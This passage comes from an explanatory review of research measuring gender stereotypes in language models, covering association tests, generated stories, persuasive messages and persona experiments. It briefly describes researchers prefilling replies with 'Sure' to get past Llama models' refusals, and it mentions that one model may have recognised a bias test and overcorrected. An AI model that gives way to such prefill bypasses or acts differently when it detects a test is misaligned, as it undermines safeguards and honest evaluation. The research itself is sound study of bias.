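- N(s, An) is the number of negative words that the model gave to Dianne, N(d, Ap) is the number of positive words that it gave to Eric, and so on.

The formula adds the share of Dianne's words that are negative to the share of Eric's that are positive, then subtracts 1. If Dianne gets three negative words and one positive, and Eric gets the reverse, the score is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 0.5. A completely stereotyped answer scores 1, an even one scores 0, and a completely reversed one scores −1.

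The label "negative" is loose, since in the career test it covers words such as "home", "wedding" and "children", which are not insults. The test can therefore detect associations that lie behind benevolent stereotypes.

The formula gives odd results when one name gets most of the words. If the model gave all eight words to Eric, Dianne's fraction would be 0/0. Grogan and colleagues add 0.01 to every denominator to prevent this, but the score would then be about −0.5, as if the model had favoured Dianne. Apsel and Jones instead divide by the number of words in each list, so the score would be a more sensible 0. The two methods agree when each name gets half the words.

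The main tests in the preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Bai and colleagues ran them on eight models between March and May 2024 and report each model's average over 50 attempts at each test.

| Model | Career or family | Science or humanities | Power or weakness |
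|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Larger models tended to score higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that tuning may have erased some associations from small models that large ones kept. They also write that all eight models showed the stereotype about boys and science, but the science scores of Alpaca and the two smaller Llama models are close enough to zero to be due to chance.

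An answer can score high even if some of its word pairings go against the stereotype. One GPT-4 answer that the researchers print scored 0.43. It paired "boy" with five of the seven sciences and "girl" with five of the seven humanities subjects, but it also paired "girl" with biology and chemistry, and "boy" with philosophy and history.

### Explicit answers and hidden associations

GPT-4 scored 0.76 for associating men with careers and women with family, although it had looked almost free of bias on older tests. In December 2023 Bai and colleagues gave it BBQ questions about gender that lacked the information needed to answer them, and it correctly declined to guess in 99.8 per cent of cases. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about hypothetical people, it answered yes for 90.3 per cent of the women and 89.5 per cent of the men. Earlier research had found that it rejected statements such as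 "women are bad at managing people". *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), reports the same contrast in models generally.

The comparison is not quite fair, because BBQ lets the model answer that it doesn't know and the association test does not. Somebody told to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" might choose Julia because the exercise seems to call for the conventional pairing. Knowing a stereotype is different from believing it or acting on it. Bai and colleagues partly accept this. They do not necessarily want models to score zero, since a model that did might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They also warn against comparing the scores with people's, which depend on response speed. They called their measure "LLM Implicit Bias" in the preprint, but by 2025 they had renamed it the more modest "LLM Word Association Test".

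Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations affect decisions, which is the more important question. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Across all the career decisions, it made the stereotyped choice 86 per cent of the time. The researchers also put the association test and a decision into the same prompt. Across all the stereotypes, a rise of one point in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

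This is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4's answer to the first task could have influenced its answer to the second. The decisions also covered the same subjects as the association test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge makes them less like real-life decisions. When the researchers asked about one student at a time instead of making GPT-4 choose between two, the difference was much smaller. GPT-4's answer was yes 91 per cent of the time for women studying science and 100 per cent for women studying the humanities.

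### Wording and refusals

A model may prefer whichever name comes first, so Bai and colleagues shuffled the names and the words. This averages out the effect of order, but the scores also depend on wording. GPT-4's career score was between 0.76 and 0.92 on three versions of the instructions, but fell to 0.17 when synonyms replaced the original words. Its power score rose from 0.16 with the original words to 0.56 with synonyms. Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 0.04 for career on one version of the instructions and 0.65 on another.

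A single wording is therefore not enough to rank models. The general finding is more reliable, because the average of the eight models was above zero for career, science and power in all four versions.

Counting refusals as scores of zero can also make a group of models look less biased. On one version of the power test, Llama 2 Chat 7B refused to answer. The preprint gives the average for all the models as 0.38, which is correct only if the refusal counts as zero. The average for the seven models that answered is 0.44.

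Grogan and colleagues started each model's reply with "Sure," because the Llama models they tested would otherwise have refused most prompts. Many still refused, and the answers obtained this way may not resemble what the models write for ordinary users.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones tested whether this changes the association scores. They switched reasoning on and off in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, with o3, which does. Llama 3.3 70B had no switch, so they added an instruction to think step by step. The table gives each score without reasoning, then with it.

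| Model | Career or family | Science or humanities | Power or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

The Claude result is the best evidence that reasoning can lower the scores, because the same model was tested with and without reasoning. GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in other ways. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the prompt with the instruction to think step by step also included an instruction to add no extra text, so the model may not have reasoned at all.

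Reasoning did not weaken all associations. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear in positive or negative contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning made no significant difference to how models paired these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones. The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out the social values that developers have trained into some models. They also acknowledge that the reasoning models may simply do better on this particular test and still be biased elsewhere. Claude scored −0.25 for power, meaning it gave women more of the powerful words, and it may have recognised the test and overcorrected. If a companion app switched reasoning off to save time or money, its users would get the version of the model with the higher association scores.

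### Guessing gender from social circumstances

*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material, drawn from 958 patient records at a French university hospital. The researchers extracted details of the patients' lives, such as occupation, marital status, smoking and drinking. Many French nouns reveal a person's gender, so they wrote both forms, as in "infirmier/infirmière" for a nurse. They then asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain. Six of the models were general ones from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and three were medical adaptations of Llama and Qwen.

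The bias score is the typical distance of a model's answers from 4. For answers x, it is

√[mean of (x − 4)²]

with a plus sign if the answers lean towards men and a minus sign if they lean towards women. The maximum is 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65, both in the male direction. The medical models were slightly more biased than the general models from which they came.

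This score combines how confident a model is with which gender it guesses more often. A model that guessed "man" for 51 patients out of 100 and "woman" for 49, with complete certainty each time, would score +3, the maximum for male bias, even though its guesses were almost evenly divided.

Most models tended to guess that patients who were manual workers or farmers were men, and that homemakers and junior office, shop and service staff were women. For manual workers, the odds of a "male" guess were between 1.36 and 17.64 times those for other patients, depending on the model. The models also guessed "male" more often for retired people and "female" more often for students. Nine young people at a French university did the same task with 100 of the records. Five relied on stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral. As a group, they shared several of the models' associations, including manual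 workers with men and homemakers with women. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that nine students are too few to represent human opinion.

The models were arguably only doing what the prompt asked, since most manual workers in France are men and "probably male" may be a sensible guess about a patient when nothing else is known. The harm is clearer when a guess overrides a known fact. Ngo and colleagues describe a model that suggested menstrual problems as a diagnosis for a patient recorded as male. The guesses also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to ignore grammatical clues to gender, all of the Qwen model's answers became "uncertain", while the Llama model refused about 80 per cent of the time.

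### Bias benchmarks in system cards

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Some of these cards still cover BBQ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity under the heading of bias and integrity. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has the same three sections. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models respond to prompts on bias and integrity much as earlier models did.

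GPT-4 answered 98 per cent of the ambiguous BBQ questions correctly in 2023, counting all the kinds of bias in the test, so later models could gain at most two points. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because it can no longer separate good models from better ones. Developers can still use it to check whether a new model has become much worse.

A companion app's prompt may also change the results. Anthropic reports in the September card that the instructions it gives the model on its own website improved how it handled harmful requests, though that finding is not about gender.

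### The case for artificial items

Critics doubt that fixed-item tests predict how models behave in use. Lum and colleagues (2025) called in their title for research to go "beyond trick tests". Bai and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies that found little connection between bias in a model's internal representations and bias in its applications. Psychologists similarly disagree about how well the Implicit Association Test predicts people's behaviour.

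Ngo and colleagues reply that their task is artificial on purpose, to isolate the stereotype. This is harder to do in conversations with companions. If Lily, the devoted girlfriend, apologises more than Marcus, the gruff detective, her gender may be the reason, but so may her role, her temperament or a ruder user. A fixed test item can keep everything the same except the name.

A name can carry associations besides gender. The power test uses the women's names Dianne, Karen, Lisa and Sandra, and "Karen" has become an insult for a demanding, overbearing woman. A model that has learned the insult might assign more of the powerful words to Karen than to another woman's name.

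Word association and forced-choice tests are easiest to defend when researchers compare one model with itself, for instance with and without a girlfriend persona. A badly chosen word then appears in both conditions, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them. But researchers have to decide in advance which stereotypes to look for. A test about careers and science will not detect that a model makes its female characters apologise too much. Researchers would see that only in what the model writes freely.

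## Stereotypes in generated text and images

When a user asks only for a story about a doctor, the model has to supply the doctor's gender, temper and home life. Free writing like this is much closer to what a companion app produces than a word-sorting task is, and the two kinds of test may give different results. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Lum and colleagues that found no significant correlation between scores on standard bias tests and bias in longer texts, including bedtime stories. However, a story has no correct answer to mark it against, so researchers first have to turn it into numbers, and their method can affect the result.

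### Counts, ratings and regard

The simplest measure of stereotyping is the number of women and men in each role. Researchers send a model the same prompt many times and identify the main character's gender in each reply. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, inferred it from the character's name, because a first-person story may never call its narrator "he" or "she". Their software was right in 98.77 per cent of 3,000 stories that they checked by hand, but a unisex name such as Alex doesn't reveal a character's gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, relied on pronouns. This requires software that can tell which character "she" refers to, and it doesn't work when a story avoids gendered pronouns.

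Many researchers use scales of warmth and competence to measure how a text portrays people, which counts don't show. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) applies these scales to generated text. Other studies use a similar pair, communion and agency. Communion is concern for other people, and agency is the assertive pursuit of one's own goals. The simplest method is to count words from a ready-made dictionary for each scale. Human readers or another model can instead rate whole texts.

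A third measure is sentiment, or how positive the wording is. A variant called regard scores how much respect a sentence shows for its subject. "She was delighted to be his servant" has positive sentiment but low regard. Both measures can miss differences between kinds of praise. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 study of job references in which ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, tended to describe women as kind and great to work with, and men as experts and standouts. All these descriptions are favourable, but an employer hiring a manager might prefer a candidate described as a standout.

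### Weighted log-odds

Weighted log-odds ranks every word by how well it distinguishes two groups of texts, so researchers don't have to choose the words in advance, as they do with a dictionary. Political scientists introduced the method in 2008 to compare the language of Democrats and Republicans.

The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by the number of other words. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 words of stories about girls and 10,000 words of stories about boys (the figures here are invented). "Garden" occurs 60 times in the girls' stories and 20 times in the boys'. Its odds are 60/9,940 and 20/9,980, about three times as high for girls, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.10. "Tiara" occurs three times in the girls' stories and never in the boys'. Its odds for boys are zero, so the ratio is infinite and "tiara" goes to the top of the ranking, even though all three occurrences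 could come from one story.

Smoothing solves the problem of the zero. The researcher adds the same imaginary text to both groups, with words in the proportions of ordinary prose. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the groups' lengths in words, a is the word's count in the imaginary text, and A is that text's length. If the imaginary text has 1,000 words and contains "garden" 4 times and "tiara" 0.5 times, δ is 0.98 for "garden" and 1.95 for "tiara".

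"Tiara" still ranks higher, so the last step is to divide δ by its approximate standard error:

√[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

This is 0.24 for "garden" and 1.51 for "tiara", because a difference based on three occurrences is much less certain than one based on eighty.

| Word | Girls' stories | Boys' stories | Log-odds ratio | After smoothing | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
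| tiara | 3 | 0 | infinite | 1.95 | 1.3 |

Researchers commonly disregard scores between −1.96 and 1.96 because chance could easily produce them. This rule keeps "garden" but excludes "tiara". The method still overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats every use of a word as independent, even though a single story set in a garden may use "garden" ten times.

### Compliments and insults in older models

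*Marked Personas*, by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), made the method well known in research on language models. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people of a stated race and gender, then looked for the words that set each group apart from white people and men, whom writers often treat as the default. Many of these words were positive, so a sentiment score would have rated much of the text as friendly. The models described Black women as "strong" and "resilient", for instance, which compliments them but also makes hardship seem their natural condition. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than those people wrote from the same prompts.

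UNESCO's *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), published with the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), covers OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. In one test, the models completed sentences that began by mentioning a person's gender. About 20 per cent of Llama 2's completions were sexist, including one that described a woman as "a sex object and a baby machine". ChatGPT's completions were positive or neutral more than 80 per cent of the time for every group in the test.

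This comparison mostly shows the effect of tuning, since ChatGPT had been tuned as a chatbot and GPT-2 and that version of Llama 2 had not. The prompts may also have exaggerated the sexism. Llama 2 wrote that "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband", which could come from an accurate history of marriage law, and a regard score does not distinguish between describing sexism and endorsing it.

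GPT-2 and Llama 2 also completed sentences about the work of British and Zulu women and men. They gave British men jobs such as driver, bank clerk and teacher, while prostitute, model and waitress appeared in about 30 per cent of the texts about British women. The study's most quoted result is that models put women in domestic roles up to four times as often as men. According to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024), only one model reached that figure, so it can't be generalised to all chatbots.

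In the part of the study that covers girls, the chatbot version of Llama 2 wrote 1,000 stories each about girls, boys, women and men. Words typical of the boys' stories included "town", "treasure" and "sea", while those typical of the girls' stories included "village", "magic" and "garden". Stories about women mentioned a husband more often than stories about men mentioned a wife. UNESCO acknowledges that the stereotypes appear without overtly offensive content.

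### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues had 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemma, write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt included the narrator (one of 12, such as a mother or an uncle), the family's country (one of 35) and whether the child was a daughter or a son, but not the child's interests. The researchers kept 62,873 stories and counted how often words from published dictionaries appeared in them.

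| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

The adjustment compares stories by the same model with the same narrator and country. Daughters' stories had 0.65 agency words for every communion word, and sons' stories had 0.76, a ratio about 16 per cent higher. The ratio was higher for sons in all 15 models that produced enough stories to analyse, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. It was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 49 per cent.

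These differences are consistent but small. In a 150-word story, a son hears on average 0.4 more agency words than a daughter, a difference no parent would notice. If each child heard one such story every night for a year, the son would hear about 1,910 agency words and the daughter about 1,760.

The dictionaries are a more serious weakness. Three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair emphasized communion (warmth), agency and other qualities more. Their judgments of communion agreed fairly well with the word counts (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlations were only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability, and none of these was clearly different from zero. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that models write warmer stories for daughters, but much less certain whether the heroes of sons' stories do more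 or are more capable. The counts also include every character, and a story for a daughter may not be about a girl.

Career words were more than twice as frequent in sons' stories, but this result is less important than it looks because the words were rare. The dictionary listed only eight of them, and they occurred 320 times in the whole collection. Three models never used one, so the ratio cannot be calculated for those models.

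The narrator's gender made little difference to agency and communion overall, but it did affect sociability. Sons' stories had about 11 per cent fewer sociable words than daughters' when the narrator was a woman, and 18 per cent fewer when the narrator was a man.

### Messages to women and men

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, looked for a similar difference in writing for adults. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 150 requests for persuasive messages, each in two versions. One version might be for a message asking a female coworker for a favour, and the other for a message asking a male coworker for the same favour. A second set of 150 requests was for political arguments aimed at women or men. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each pair of replies on 19 qualities, on a scale from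 −3 to 3.

The models' messages to women were generally more affectionate, polite and emotional, and focused more on the relationship. Messages to men were more direct, appealed more to logic and focused more on the task. For example, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that learning a language would be a "game-changer" for his career, and to a sister that it would be a chance to spend time together. All 13 models showed significant differences. Newer models were not necessarily better, as the gap was significantly larger in GPT-5's messages than in GPT-4.1's.

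A model that judges other models could have stereotypes of its own, so Pauli and colleagues checked the results for Llama 3.3. Replacing words such as "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the judge's scores, and a different judge produced a similar pattern. Human readers also found the women's versions warmer and the men's more assertive. These checks make it unlikely that the difference came from the judge. The test may still overstate the difference in ordinary use, because few people write "my female coworker" when they want to swap a shift, and a model could reasonably treat the word "female" as a hint that gender matters.

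GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many requests for political arguments that the researchers excluded these models from the political analysis. The political results therefore cover only the ten models that were more willing to write such arguments for a female or male audience.

GPT-5-mini also answered in 15 languages besides English. The pattern was similar in all of them, and the size of the gap did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where each language is spoken. This test covered only one model, so it can't establish that the pattern holds across languages generally.

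### More women, in the same order

Studies agree less about how often models make their characters women. Chen and colleagues prompted ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, and repeated each prompt 75 times. Depending on the model, women were typically between 65 and just over 80 per cent of the main characters. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. Most of the lawyers were women, although people think of lawyers as slightly more likely to be men.

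GPT-2 XL, a much older model, made the main character a man in 82 per cent of its stories. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have since overcorrected when tuning their models. This is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for the character's full name. Models reuse a small set of names, and if the most common ones happen to be female, many characters will be women, whether they are lawyers, plumbers or pilots.

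The "same stereotypes" in the paper's title refers to how the model ranks occupations by gender balance. For example, if a model made 95 per cent of nurses, 80 per cent of teachers and 55 per cent of mechanics women, it would write too many women in every job but still rank the jobs in the stereotypical order. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's ranking had a τ of 0.57 with people's ratings of how male each job seems, and 0.54 with American labour statistics.

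All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the statistics, and the paper concludes that they reflect stereotypes more than reality. The difference is slight, however. For GPT-4o, about 78 per cent of pairs agreed with the ratings and 77 per cent with the statistics. The ratings date from 2003, and the statistics combine some jobs, such as writers and authors, which may reduce the agreement. An earlier paper, *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek and Dockum, 2023), found that four models' choices of occupation matched people's perceptions better than they matched official statistics, and exaggerated both.

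Mickel and colleagues, cited by Finkley and colleagues, found that models still described women and men differently after they had begun to write about more women. This is better evidence for the “more women, with the same stereotyped traits” summary that people sometimes give of this research than the study by Chen and colleagues, which did not measure traits. The bedtime stories and persuasive messages are also consistent with that summary, although they varied the reader's gender and not the character's.

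### Where the women disappear

Newer models do not write more women in every kind of text. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports that models wrote male characters much more often than female ones when the prompt gave no hints about the character. Stories about animals have almost no female characters.

Finkley and colleagues gave six models an unfinished line in which an animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the line did not state its gender. The animal was male in 40.6 per cent of the 23,800 stories and female in 2.2 per cent. The rest used "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear". GPT-5.1 made the animal male most often, in 65.2 per cent of its stories, compared with 40.2 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it female most often,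 in 3.8 per cent. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. Changing the models' temperature setting made little difference.

The researchers suspect that developers have taught models to avoid gender when it is unclear, and that this removes mostly females. They compared the models with 1,327 people who had completed nearly the same line about a river for *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. People made 39.8 per cent of the animals male and 13.4 per cent female. In the models' river stories, 31.6 per cent were male and 2.8 per cent female, so people were nearly five times as likely as models to write a female animal. The ratio is six if the models' other stories are included, but people saw only the river line. Models also wrote fewer males than people did, but among animals with a gender, 92 per cent were male in the models' river stories and 75 per cent in people's.

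Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* that language also affects gender stereotyping. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and three adapted to Indian or African languages, answered the same questions and then wrote material for films, videos, podcasts and images about someone in each role.

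When asked directly, the general-purpose models gave answers equivalent to men filling 44 per cent of the roles on average, and they broadly agreed with people in each country. In the material they wrote, men filled 66 per cent of the roles. Men's share of cooks rose from 16 per cent in the direct answers to 79 per cent in the written material. Six of the eight models shifted towards men by a statistically significant amount. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, also shifted towards men, but not significantly. Only UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, shifted towards women. Its developers had trained it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, which suggests that training text can outweigh the general tendency towards men.

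Outside the United States, the shift was small and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, and there was no effect in Hausa. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of the problem for many Indian and Nigerian users.

Kazemi and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Chen and colleagues' results to differences in roles, countries and languages, and to the use of pronouns instead of names to identify gender. The form of the request probably matters too. A model may use different learned patterns when naming a lawyer in a novel than when writing a Hindi film scene about a cook.

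Models can also add gender to writing that had none. For *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote 640 short texts, some of which avoided gendered pronouns. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote them as journalism or comedy. Where the original had no pronoun or used "they", the models often added a gendered pronoun that fitted the stereotype, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. A social worker became a "nice lady". If the noun suggested neither gender, the models added "he" more often than "she". They rarely changed an existing "he" or "she", making errors in under 5 per cent of cases. Someone who accepts a rewrite may not notice that it has added a stereotype.

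### Images and comparisons with people

An image generator can't leave out a surgeon's gender as easily as a writer can by repeating "the surgeon". Image generators also learn from skewed material. Guilbeault and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that gender bias was stronger in online images than in online text. A 2023 audit by Bianchi and colleagues, which Kazemi and colleagues cite, found that image generators amplified demographic stereotypes at large scale.

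The most direct recent comparison with people is by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck, in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* (2026). They examined stereotypes of warmth and competence in ChatGPT models' ratings, stories and images. Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, reports that the models reproduced differences between women and men, and that these differences were larger than those in material from people. Wölfle and Schmuck call the findings alarming. They argue that correcting a model will not be enough while its training data remain biased, and they warn journalists and advertisers against relying on its text and images.

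Using ratings, stories and pictures is sensible, because a model might rate women and men equally and still draw them differently. But the model's ratings are harder to compare with people's, because someone who believes that men are more competent may not admit it in a questionnaire, which would make the model look more prejudiced by comparison. This is less of a problem for stories and pictures, since people who make them may not realise that they are being checked for stereotypes.

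### The choice of reference

The three studies that counted characters would receive different verdicts under different yardsticks.

| What the models wrote | Against an even split | Against real life, or beliefs about it | Against human stories and media |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 106 occupations (Chen and colleagues) | Too many women | Too many women, in a stereotyped order | No comparison |
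| Talking animals (Finkley and colleagues) | Too few females | Does not apply | Too few females |
| People in 22 roles (Kazemi and colleagues) | Too many men | Too many men | Fewer men than in film and television |

An even split between men and women is easy to calculate, and easy to defend for invented characters because fiction doesn't have to match the census. But if the split applied to each job separately, half of all fictional midwives would be men, which readers might find odd. An average across many stories can also look equal even if all the nurses are women and all the engineers are men.

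A model that matches labour statistics presents today's inequality as normal, however objective the statistics seem. The statistics may also be wrong. In the United States, answers to Kazemi and colleagues' survey correlated strongly with official figures (0.95), although only 30 Americans took part. In India the correlation was 0.42 overall but 0.89 for formal occupations, such as doctor and engineer. Most of the disagreement was about informal work, where official surveys undercount women. A model that matched the Indian statistics would repeat the undercount.

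Human writing is the natural baseline for judging whether models make stereotypes worse, but it sets a low standard. Film and television have about three men for every woman, so a model whose characters are 66 per cent men looks comparatively fair. ScienceAlert reports that male animals appear twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books, while *The Pudding*'s readers wrote three male animals for every female. The models' animal stories had nearly 19 males for every female, a much larger imbalance than in either human comparison.

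Kazemi and colleagues conclude that whether a model should follow local opinion or always balance the genders is a value judgement for the companies that use models, policymakers and the people affected. Following local opinion also means following prejudices that local people may be trying to change, while always balancing the genders imposes the developers' values instead.

Stereotypes about traits are even harder to assess, because labour surveys don't measure traits such as gentleness. Researchers therefore usually compare what a model writes for or about women with what it writes for or about men, and treat any difference as suspect. That is a reasonable default when a prompt reveals only gender, as in the bedtime stories. It works less well when users have said what they like, since any girl or boy who asks for a story about a kind princess should get one.

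## Experiments that give a model a gendered persona

In most of the tests described so far, the model had no persona. The most direct way to test whether a persona amplifies gender stereotypes is to ask one model the same questions with and without the persona, changing nothing else.

### Toxicity, reasoning and emotions

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues assigned 90 personas to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Most were public figures such as Muhammad Ali and Steve Jobs. The researchers asked each persona to say something bad about countries, religions, genders and other subjects, and software scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 without a persona, 0.22 for female personas and 0.26 for male ones.

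The paper's best-known result, a sixfold rise in toxicity, comes from personas such as "a terrible person" (0.64), whose descriptions already suggest toxic speech. The difference between women and men is hard to interpret because the personas were individuals with their own reputations. They included 15 dictators, who averaged 0.40 and would have raised the male average if it included them. When ChatGPT completed unfinished sentences as these personas instead, women and men both averaged 0.13. Playing a famous person made ChatGPT more toxic, but there is little evidence that the person's gender was the reason.

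Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested whether a persona changes how well a model reasons. They used 24 sets of questions, on subjects from mathematics to law, and 19 personas, such as "a woman" and "a physically disabled person". They included the persona "a human" to check whether role-play itself lowered the scores, and it did not. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did not lose a significant amount of accuracy as a man or a woman. As a physically disabled person, it lost over a third of its accuracy, and its answers sometimes included the claim that its disability prevented it from doing calculations.

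Other models gave different results. In the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 23 of the 24 sets of questions showed a significant difference between at least two gender personas, compared with 13 in Llama 2 70B. These counts are based on the two gender personas that differed most on each set, which could be a man and a non-binary person. In GPT-4 Turbo, no gender persona scored significantly differently from "a human". A finding about one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next version.

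In *Men are Angry, Women are Sad*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 to take the role of a man or a woman, which is closer to what companions do. They then described an event and asked for the main emotion the persona would feel. The 7,586 events came from an international survey in which people described times when they felt anger, joy, shame or another strong emotion. The models gave about 213,000 usable answers.

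| Emotion | Times attributed to women | Times attributed to men |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7,042 | 13,173 |
| Sadness | 10,635 | 6,886 |
| Fear | 12,589 | 10,604 |
| Joy | 6,520 | 4,415 |
| Pride | 1,392 | 3,275 |

Llama 2 70B attributed anger to men five times as often as to women. Mistral 7B showed the smallest differences.

The survey recorded what people had felt, so the researchers could check the answers of one model, Llama 2 13B. With a male persona, it identified 93 per cent of the events that had made people angry, but only 51 per cent of the events it labelled "anger" had caused anger. With a female persona, it identified 49 per cent of the angry events, and more than half of the events it labelled "sadness" had caused some other emotion. One woman had reported feeling angry after a serious argument with someone dear to her. For this event, the smaller Llama 2 7B predicted anger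 with a male persona and sadness with a female one.

This is amplification relative to people's own reports. The study had no baseline, so it does not measure amplification by the persona. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which can exaggerate slight preferences. People do not stereotype all women as sad. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, by Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, mentions the stereotype of the angry Black woman and extends this research to race, skin tone and pictures.

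### Girlfriends, husbands and partners

None of these personas had a relationship with the user. In 2025, Grogan and colleagues tested personas that did, using Llama 2 (with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). A short system prompt told the model to adopt the identity of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner, while the baseline had no system prompt. In two of the three experiments, some prompts also gave the user a role, as in "and I am your wife". All three experiments were about abuse and control, because the researchers were concerned about users who mistreat their companions.

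The first experiment used the word association test described earlier, with new lists. One list, on submissiveness, adapted the list about power and weakness. Another mixed violent words, such as "hit" and "humiliate", with supportive ones, such as "respect". A third did the same with descriptions of behaviour, such as "call you names" and "listen attentively to you". The model had to divide each list between a man and a woman, or between an attractive person and an ugly one.

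In Llama 3 70B, female personas scored highest on the two lists about abuse, above the baseline. On submissiveness, the trait that most worries critics of AI girlfriends, they scored lowest and the baseline scored highest, so telling the model that it was somebody's girlfriend made its associations less stereotyped. In the other four models, personas generally lowered the scores.

It isn't clear that the high scores on abuse fit a stereotype. A high score means the model gave more of the violent words to the woman (or the ugly person). Pairing "wife" with "hit" could make her the victim or the attacker, and only the first is the usual stereotype. With "call you names", the wife would more naturally be the one calling names.

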